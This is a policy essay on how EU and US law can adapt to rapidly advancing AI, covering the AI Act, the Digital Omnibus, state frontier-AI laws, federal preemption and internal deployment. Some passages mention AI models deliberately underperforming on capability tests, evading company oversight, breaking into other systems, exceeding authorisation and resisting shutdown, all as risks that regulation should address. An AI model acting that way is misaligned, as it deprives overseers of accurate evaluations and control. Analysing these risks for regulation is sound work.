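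A future federal agency could have wider powers, but only if Congress granted them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might respond to a requirement that developers get government approval before releasing a model. It concludes that Congress would have to pass a new statute, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. An agency therefore could not easily use an old consumer protection law to create a licensing system for AGI.

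A clear statute from Congress would overcome the major questions objection in the United States, but EU legislators cannot delegate essential choices, however clearly they write the law.

Even with a new statute, an American agency would be slow to make rules. To issue a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and then defend the final rule if someone sues. It can skip the comment period for "good cause", but courts interpret that exception narrowly. Mark and Scher, who support strict controls on dangerous AI, warn that these procedures may be too burdensome for a technology that advances so quickly.

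### Who makes the political choices

Elected legislators have less control over rules that officials can change quickly. Critics of the AI Act's flexible design make this objection most strongly about standards, because private bodies write them and large companies can afford to send more experts to the meetings than charities can. Political decisions can then look technical. For instance, a committee that defines an acceptable error rate for a recruitment program is also deciding how many people may be treated unfairly. The legal scholar Paul Ohm has defended laws written for specific technologies partly because legislators have to revisit them when the technology changes.

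Defenders can reply that legislators keep control of the most important choices. They wrote the duties and decided which details the Commission could change. Parliament or the Council can reject a delegated act or withdraw the Commission's power to adopt them. And if efficient models escape the upper tier because nobody can update the threshold in time, companies will decide how much safety testing those models receive.

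I find this reply convincing for the compute threshold, where the Commission would be adjusting a number for a purpose that legislators had set. It is less convincing for the Code, because Parliament has no veto over it and the companies that sign it largely decide how much systemic risk is acceptable. That is one of the most political questions, and the people exposed to a possible catastrophe would have little say in it.

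Legislators could set a maximum acceptable risk in the Act and leave the methods for estimating risk to the Code. They might find it very hard to agree on a figure, and the estimates would still be uncertain, but voters would know who had set the limit. Another option is a sunset clause, under which a rule written by officials would expire after a few years unless Parliament confirmed it. This would guarantee a debate, though a useful rule could lapse because Parliament was busy or divided.

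### Duties that tighten automatically

Legislators could avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance what happens when AI reaches a given ability. The compute threshold already works like this, since the duty to notify the Commission applies without any new decision by officials. A capability trigger would depend on a measurement of what the model can do instead of the compute used to train it.

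*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes "if-then" rules for ministries, courts and other public bodies that use AI. Each body would monitor several abilities, including how long a system can work alone, how well it uses tools and how reliable it is in a particular field. If an ability or a pattern of incidents reached a preset level, stricter controls would apply automatically, such as independent review, closer human oversight or suspension. Each body would also review its rules every three or six months.

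A tax office might, for example, let an AI system draft letters but require a second official to check its work once the system could complete a whole audit alone. Xavier designed the framework for organisations that use AI, not for those that develop it, and did not test it in practice. The same idea could still work in a statute for developers. Its main advantage is that legislators would make the political choice before an emergency, and officials would only have to determine whether the trigger had been met.

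It is difficult to establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose a law imposed stricter duties on a developer once its model completed at least half of a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. With 100 independent tasks, a model whose true success rate was 45% would still reach the threshold by luck about 18% of the time. A model with a true rate of 55% would miss it about 13% of the time. If the developer could run the test three times and report only the lowest score, it would have about a 35% chance of avoiding the stricter duties for the stronger model.

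More tasks would help. With 1,000 of them, the weaker model would reach the trigger by luck only about once in 1,000 attempts. But good tests of advanced abilities are expensive to write, and developers might train their models on the tasks once they became public. So the regulator would need a large supply of secret tasks, and someone other than the developer would have to run the tests or at least watch them being run.

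The test also has to measure the ability that matters. AI systems perform unevenly across tasks, so a high score does not show that a system is reliable. Underestimating a system is more dangerous. A model might fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it deliberately performed badly, and then succeed when a customer used it differently. A law would have to specify the tools and time allowed, and regulators would need to update those details as testing methods improved. The trigger would therefore depend on the same updating procedures it was supposed to avoid.

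The first automatic consequences should be ones that do little harm if the measurement is wrong. For example, a developer whose model scores high could have to notify the AI Office and let outside experts test the model. If the score was wrong, this would waste a few weeks of work. A ban on sales could do much more harm to a company that had done nothing wrong, so officials should confirm the result before imposing one.

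The EU could build part of this without new legislation. Article 51 allows the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, so it could use a model's score on a specified test as an indicator of high-impact capabilities. Reaching that score would count towards placing the model in the upper tier, however little compute the developer had used, and the developer would then have the same duties as others in that tier. If legislators wanted an AGI to trigger something stricter, such as a pause in training, they would have to write that into the Act.

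## Changing the law itself

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act in about eight months, far less time than the Act took to pass, but the amendment mainly postponed and simplified duties. So far, legislators in Europe and the United States have added safeguards most readily while a bill was still under negotiation, and have more often delayed or softened laws after passing them.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

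The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI. A program that screened job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not, but the proposal did not address a single model that could do both. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, pointed out this gap in a public consultation in August 2021, as did others. Uuk works for the institute.

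National governments responded first. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed a separate provision on general-purpose systems. It would have exempted them until someone gave them a regulated use, which would have written the existing gap into the law. France took over the chair in January 2022 and proposed duties for the providers of such systems. In the position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, governments agreed that these providers should have certain obligations. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, and national officials had been negotiating the text for months, so ChatGPT can hardly have prompted it.

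Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed tiered duties for "foundation models", large models that other companies can adapt to many uses. Negotiators reconciled the two positions in December 2023, and their deal became the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, with an upper tier for those that pose systemic risk.

Legislators therefore agreed on rules about a year after ChatGPT's release. Companies and regulators then had much longer to wait:

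| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts its position | June 2023 | 6 |
| Parliament and the Council reach a deal | December 2023 | 12 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 |
| The duties apply to new models | August 2025 | 32 |
| The Commission can fine developers | August 2026 | 44 |
| The duties apply to models sold before August 2025 | August 2027 | 56 |

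In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, argues that the risk-based approach "collapsed" when large language models cut across sectors, and that policymakers had to add a second layer of rules based on capability. On this reading, the law was obsolete before it passed, despite its broad drafting. Uuk replies that critics had found the gap before ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore", and that the institutions then repaired the bill.

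Uuk's account of the events is better. "Collapsed" is also too strong, because legislators kept the rules on high-risk uses, which still make up much of the Act. But his account doesn't show that the EU could do the same again. ChatGPT appeared while the bill was still being negotiated, so Parliament could add new rules to it. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, the Commission would have had to draft a new proposal and restart the legislative procedure. Legislators would probably be in that position if AGI arrived in 2031.

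### The Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus is the only evidence so far of how quickly the EU can amend the Act once it is in force. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal in early May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. The process took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with almost 1,200 for the original Act.

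The political process lasted longer than that count. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement, traces the EU's simplification campaign to October 2024, when national leaders asked the institutions to respond to two reports on Europe's weak competitiveness. The change took 21 months from that request.

Legislators also had an unusual deadline. They intended to finish before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply, according to a European Parliament press release republished by Pubaffairs Bruxelles. Anyone who wanted a delay needed a new law by that date. A stricter amendment would have no such deadline. If the Commission proposed a licence for training AGI, opponents of the licence could keep the existing law by letting the negotiations drag on. A law that adds duties would therefore probably take longer than eight months, unless an emergency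 put similar pressure on both institutions.

The Omnibus changed how general-purpose models are supervised. It did not change the most important provisions for these models, which are the definitions, the rules on systemic risk and the developers' duties. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that legislators did not suspend or defer those duties.

The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models. Under the amended Act, it alone also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, even if one company in a corporate group makes the model and another makes the product. It has the same role for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Union also gave it the power to enter business premises, copy records, order a company to explain its system and make the company's promises legally binding.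 For each day that a company refuses to comply, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income.

National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts, AI in regulated products, and systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide. They also supervise other organisations that use an AI developer's product. If they suspect the developer has broken the rules, they can ask the AI Office to act, and it must tell them within four months whether it will.

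This arrangement suits AGI fairly well. If a company offered an AGI only as its own assistant, one regulator could examine the model and the product together, instead of leaving the product to authorities in 27 countries. But until the high-risk rules apply, the AI Office has fewer rules to enforce against such a product, mainly those on prohibited practices and transparency. Four months could also be a long time to wait for a reply about an AGI already causing harm.

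Legislators treated newer kinds of AI lightly. For example, a new annex lists "agentic AI" among the emerging technologies for which conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that check some high-risk products, can seek approval. The Commission can update this list by delegated act. The entry helps ensure that someone is qualified to check an AI agent, but places no duty on the companies that build agents.

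The Omnibus delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12. The delay also lets more systems qualify for a lasting exemption. A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new units of the same type. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be exempt in 2036. Replacing the program's old model with an AGI would probably count as a significant change and end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

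Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. She wanted legislators to cut more requirements because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could also complain about the lost time. Neither side got what it wanted, so both have a reason to ask for another amendment before December 2027.

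Legislators can also fail to pass anything. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have harmonised the rules on compensation and proof for people harmed by AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, notably because of differences between national legal systems, and has not proposed a replacement, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. A separate directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, extends liability for defective products to software, including AI.

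### From California's veto to a group of similar state laws

California needed two attempts to pass a frontier AI law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he called for rules that could adapt to a young technology.

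Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new law has no shutdown or audit requirement. It still covers models based on their training compute, so it does little to answer his objection about small models. He seems to have accepted a compute threshold once it came with lighter duties. California took 23 months to get from the first bill to a law in force.

New York took about a year to pass and amend its RAISE Act. Legislators introduced the bill in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and they passed the amendments in early 2026. The June version would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but kept the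 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. A state can act faster if it borrows text that another state has already negotiated, and companies find similar laws easier to follow. But the states also copy each other's gaps. New York's law now shares California's single-incident requirement, for example, so closing that gap would take an amendment in each state.

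Colorado has gone furthest in softening an AI law. Its 2024 AI Act covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled and about six weeks before the Act would have taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notice requirements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

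Industry opposition doesn't always stop new AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the signing as one of several setbacks for technology companies' campaign for a single national standard.

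### Federal preemption after the 2026 elections

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. At the start of December 2026, no federal statute preempted state laws on frontier AI. The Senate had rejected one attempt in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to get much the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under its theory, a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC argues that neither the president nor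 the agency has the power to override state law. The argument looks strong against the executive order, because a president cannot repeal a state law by decree.

Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws. In June 2026, a discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal largely with risk transparency and incident reporting. The word "new" might mean that California could keep SB 53 but not strengthen it as the technology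 changed.

The bill's prospects changed with the November elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep more protective ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

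Suppose the federal law gave developers seven days to report an incident. New York would lose its 72-hour deadline under full preemption but could keep it under a federal floor. The comparison would be harder if the federal law covered near misses as well as injuries, while a state law had a shorter deadline but covered only injuries, because neither would be more protective in every respect. Someone would have to decide which law applied, and companies might face years of litigation in the meantime.

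According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision would also cover recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors with few people involved. Developers would have to disclose such work and have it audited. The revision added this subject within about four months of the bill's introduction. As with the AI Act in 2023, legislators found it relatively easy to add a new risk to a text that was not yet final.

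The president, whose March 2026 framework asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", could still veto the bill. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

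Some bills in this Congress anticipate much more powerful AI. According to the same law firm, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a frontier model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public. It would define superintelligence in law, partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. AI agents had already broken into other companies' systems in 2026, so the ability to enter secured systems would not by itself distinguish superintelligence from existing models.

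Preemption matters for adaptation because it determines how many legislatures can respond to a new risk. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said that states should keep authority over matters such as deepfakes and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He also opposed the three-year preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, the largest models would use about 125 times as much after three years.

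Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, replied that companies need one harmonised standard and that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, but this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions and is mostly extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The argument about conflicting rules is more persuasive for consumer products than for frontier models, whose few developers can afford to comply with several similar laws.

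### Devices that bring legislators back to a law

A sunset clause can end a whole statute, not only a rule written by officials, unless legislators renew it. Legislators must then decide whether to keep the law, but they may not consider it carefully. Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act that were about to expire. The EU's temporary law allowing messaging companies to scan for child abuse material was due to end in August 2024, but legislators extended it to April 2026 because they had not agreed on a permanent one.

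These cases suggest that a sunset clause helps whoever gains if legislators do nothing. If the AI Act's model chapter expired in 2030 and Parliament and the Council couldn't agree on a new one, developers' duties under the chapter would end, perhaps just as AGI arrived. Putting expiry dates on exemptions would be safer. For instance, legislators could end the exemption for older high-risk systems in 2030 unless they renewed it. A time limit on preemption works the same way, because states would regain their powers if Congress was deadlocked.

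Experimental legislation applies a rule for a limited period, or only to some people or places, and requires an evaluation before legislators extend it. France's constitution has allowed such laws since 2003. The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, are similar but mainly test the product rather than the rule. The Omnibus lets the AI Office set up a sandbox for the whole EU.

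The American states are closer to a real experiment. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy". He withdrew his bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it. For frontier AI, though, the results would be hard to interpret, because the same few companies operate in every state. A developer that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours will probably tell California at the same time, and then nobody could find out what difference New York's shorter deadline had made.

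Schrepel proposes building adaptation into the law. Companies would report machine-readable data, and regulators would track the law's good and bad effects. Legislators would set thresholds in advance, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies, and revise the law when the data passed one. He argues in The Regulatory Review that the Act has no continuous monitoring and that revision is limited to yearly reviews. The second point is wrong, since the Commission can propose an amendment at any time, as it did with the Omnibus. But a numerical threshold would make it harder for the Commission to ignore a problem.

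Which measure triggers a revision would matter a great deal. Suppose a product with 10 million users causes 40 serious incidents a year. If the number of users doubles and the product becomes no more dangerous, it will cause 80. A threshold of 50 incidents would force a revision only because the product had become more popular. A company could also stay below the threshold by reporting fewer incidents. A rate per million users would solve the first problem but not the second. For loss of control, any count of harm might come too late, because the first serious incident could be the catastrophe. Near misses and signs of deception in tests would be better triggers.

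Reaching a threshold also doesn't determine what the revision should contain. Schrepel's two examples would probably call for opposite changes, since many incidents suggest stricter rules and high costs suggest looser ones. And one parliament can't force a later one to pass an amendment, so the Act could at most require the Commission to publish a proposal within a few months or explain why none was needed.

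The main objection to all these devices is that reopening a law also gives people a chance to weaken it. Large developers can afford to prepare for every review, while the people at risk from a future AGI are mostly not organised to lobby. The Omnibus and Colorado's replacement law support this worry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after the Omnibus had passed, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

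Legislators can weaken a law without a scheduled review, so the objection is weaker than it looks. Nothing in the AI Act required the Omnibus, and Colorado's legislators rewrote their Act under pressure from lawsuits. A review can also make a law stricter. The EU used the Omnibus to ban "nudification" apps, and Trahan's revision would protect stronger state laws that her original bill might have blocked. The most important choice is which rules apply if the review ends in deadlock. If the existing duties stay in force until legislators replace them, opponents need a majority to remove them.

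## AI used inside a company before any release

Legislators can respond to a new kind of AI only if they know it exists. A developer might use the first AGI for months before anyone outside the company could, and might use it partly to build its successor. Researchers call a company's use of its own unreleased models for its own work "internal deployment". If each model helped to build the next, a company could get several generations ahead of anything a regulator had examined.

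Companies already use their models before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

The versions staff use can also be riskier than the ones customers get. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), developers often work internally with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change experimental code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

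### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It had reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and tools in May. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the system's priorities.

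These are the companies' own figures, and outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put the share of AI-written code at about 90% by January 2026. That is higher than the company's later figure for May, so the two numbers probably count different things and are hard to compare.

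Even if measured accurately, the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI cuts that to zero. The remaining work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, would still take 60% of the original time, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast.

Other evidence weighs against a sustained acceleration. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents still needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Epoch AI found that the best score on its combined index of many benchmarks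 had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was close to that trend.

Two case studies are too few to settle the question, and the index may lag, since developers had done much of the work on the autumn 2026 models before Anthropic's figure rose. For now, AI seems to be doing much more of the work without making progress accelerate year after year. Laws written for the rapid arrival of general intelligence have to allow for the possibility that this acceleration starts inside a company first.

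### The research exclusions in the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a model being "placed on the market", which means first supplied in the EU, paid or free, for distribution or use in the course of business. AI systems have a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". Article 2(1)(a), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, applies both triggers to systems but only the first to models.

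The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. This clearly covers a model that engineers are still training and testing. Read literally, it could also cover an AGI used to design its successor, because that is research. Recital 97 is narrower and refers to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities, so an AGI that also reviewed the company's contracts would be outside it. On either wording, the exclusion ends once the model is on the market, so how long it lasts depends on what counts as being on the market.

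Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work on a model but not work done with it, so the exemption would end when staff start using the finished system, even if no customer ever does.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer has built and put into service solely for "scientific research and development". The Act doesn't define the phrase, but recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals law, to tell the two apart. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they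 can study deception, but not a system that makes the company's next commercial model cheaper to train.

Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and its purpose is purely scientific, so scale is a poor guide to whether a project is scientific. Purpose can be unclear too, since a discovery about how neural networks learn may be used in a product a year later. But a company could hardly claim that an AGI used mainly to build products for sale had science as its sole purpose.

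### Whether internal use counts as placing on the market

Under the narrowest interpretation of the law, a developer has no duties for a model that only it uses. Legislators applied the term "putting into service" to systems but not to models, and a court could treat the omission as deliberate.

The main argument that the EU AI Act covers internal models is based on the systems built around them. To do useful work, an internal model needs tools, memory and access to the company's computers, and adding these makes it part of an AI system. If the company puts that system into service for its own use in the EU, the model counts as being on the market under the Act's *Recital 97*. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most general-purpose models that companies use internally for real work. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also finds the narrow interpretation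 unpersuasive.

A broader argument is that using a model in one's own business is already a commercial use "on the Union market". The EU's deforestation law defines commercial activity to include a company's own use. Pistillo doubts that courts would accept this argument, because it would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

The argument from integration is better, but the next sentence of recital 97 complicates it by exempting a company's own model from the duties when the model is used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The recital then states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.

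The Commission has not explained these sentences consistently. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the European Commission stated that the exception for internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gave internal use as an example of placing on the market if the use is essential for a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU. Neither that example nor the summary in the Commission's *General FAQ* separately mentions systemic risk.

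The difference matters for an AGI that writes training code. Under the 2024 answer, the exception would not apply because the AGI would be in the upper tier. Under the later example, the Commission would have to show that writing the code was essential for something the company sells. That might not be hard if the company's main product was its next model and its staff could no longer build one without AI.

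The EU AI Act seems better interpreted as covering models with systemic risk that a company uses internally before release, at least when staff in the EU use them. But this interpretation depends heavily on a recital, and a developer would have a respectable case against it in court.

The rules are clearer for a model that the developer intends to sell, since the duties to notify the Commission and reduce systemic risks can begin long before release. But under the Act, a provider is someone who both develops a model and places it on the market. A company that had not decided whether to sell could argue that it was not yet a provider, then release the model a year later and be accused of missing the deadline. The Commission had promised to clarify the duties that apply during development, but the law firm Orrick compared the texts in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*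 (2025) and found no significant explanation.

### What regulators learn before release

Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept fairly strict duties before they release a model. They must evaluate the model throughout its lifecycle, including when they give it more computing power or new tools. They may continue developing or using it only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories must consider it.

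The AI Office learns much less than the signatory. The signatory must submit a Model Report, a detailed account of a model's abilities and test results, only when it places the model on the market, so an AGI might already have built its successor by the time the report arrived. The report must describe how the signatory has used the model to develop other models and how it plans to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months.

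California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, explicitly covers AI used inside a company. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter. Their published safety frameworks must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the law doesn't define "extensively."

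New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions and adds a register of large developers, which they must renew every two years. Kwon and Casper's comparison of the laws gives this result for a model that never leaves the company, assuming that the EU rules cover it:

| Information for the regulator | EU, from a Code signatory | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the company's safety process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
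| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed test results | No | No | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The American summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which in both states means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore report accurately every quarter without mentioning that its research had become three times as fast, unless its assessment linked the speedup to such a catastrophe.

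The rules are also weak on gradual change, because both the Code and the state laws largely let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment or disclosure. If training raised an internal model's score on some measure of ability by 1% every night, no single update would look important, but after 90 days the score would be almost two and a half times as high.

Employees may notice what the regular reports leave out. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they raise concerns. Legislators removed contractors from that protection while narrowing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

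### Four cases

Suppose a San Francisco company with large revenues trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and lets only its own staff use it, including 20 engineers in Dublin. The company has all the upper-tier duties if the argument from integration is right, because the Dublin engineers' use then places the model on the EU market, but it has none if the narrow interpretation is right. The company could avoid the dispute by blocking access from Dublin. In California, it would have to cover the model in its framework and send the quarterly summaries, but it would not have to publish a transparency report until a third party gets access.

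Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, to selected partners under Project Glasswing. Mondaq reports that the company wanted to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare. The EU definition of placing a model on the market requires neither payment nor a minimum number of customers, so supplying the model to a single partner for business use in the EU would very probably qualify. California law also treats giving partners access for their own work as deployment.

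Restricted release is therefore easier to classify than internal use. According to Mondaq, the guidance on systemic risk also includes staged access and vetted users among its suggested safeguards. But the EU's Scientific Panel would have less evidence for an alert, and the AI Office would depend more on the developer's own report.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the version that comes out of pre-training, for further training.

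GPT-6.1's status under EU law depends on which pre-training run it came from. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If GPT-6.1 came from the same run as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra on the EU market, then GPT-6.1 was legally a new version of that model. OpenAI would still have to assess and reduce its risks, even after cancelling the release. If GPT-6.1 came from a new run, it was a separate model that had not reached the market, and the dispute about internal use would apply to it.

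In either case, cancelling one version doesn't start a new lifecycle. If OpenAI trained the same base model further and released the result under another name, it would legally still be the same model, and the failed tests would be part of its history. In California, a cancelled release does not by itself require a report, but OpenAI would have to include GPT-6.1 in its summaries if the company assessed catastrophic risk from using the model internally.

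If a company neither sold its AGI in the EU nor let staff there use it, the model chapter would almost certainly not apply. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an AI researcher abroad and shares the results with its European staff. But this provision applies to systems, not models, so it would not trigger the duties on systemic risk.

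The EU might learn about such an AGI only through the models it designed. If the company sold a smaller model designed by the AGI in Europe, that model would need its own documentation and, if it was in the upper tier, its own risk assessment, but the AGI would remain outside the Act. New York's law is also limited by geography, covering only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

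### Whether the law should cover internal use

The first argument for extending the law is that starting the strictest duties at release gives a company an incentive to keep its best model to itself, since it can postpone those duties and still benefit from the research the model does. Kwon and Casper add that decisions about internal models determine what the public will use later, but customers, journalists and competitors can't see those decisions. Pistillo points out that, under the narrow interpretation, the Act could apply to an internal system built on a specialist model but not to one built on a far more capable general model.

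A model can also cause harm without a release, as when AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026. Thieves could also copy a model's weights and remove the safeguards. This is one reason CFG proposed in 2024 that outsiders evaluate the next generation of models before development and again before deployment. Other dangerous industries accept early supervision. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a medicine on people.

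The most familiar objection is that a duty to report every experimental model would slow useful research, since a laboratory may train many in a year and soon abandon most of them. The duty could even hinder safety research, which sometimes needs models deliberately trained to behave badly. A high compute threshold and an exemption for contained experiments would address much of this problem. Deciding when an experiment has become ordinary work would be harder, because a company can gradually come to rely on a model without ever deciding to deploy it.

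Developers also worry about trade secrets, since a description of how AI speeds up their research might be the most valuable thing a competitor could read. To protect confidentiality, the California Legislature requires the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before passing on reports of safety incidents or employees' concerns. This seems adequate for short summaries, but a regulator that held detailed test results or model weights would need security as good as the developer's.

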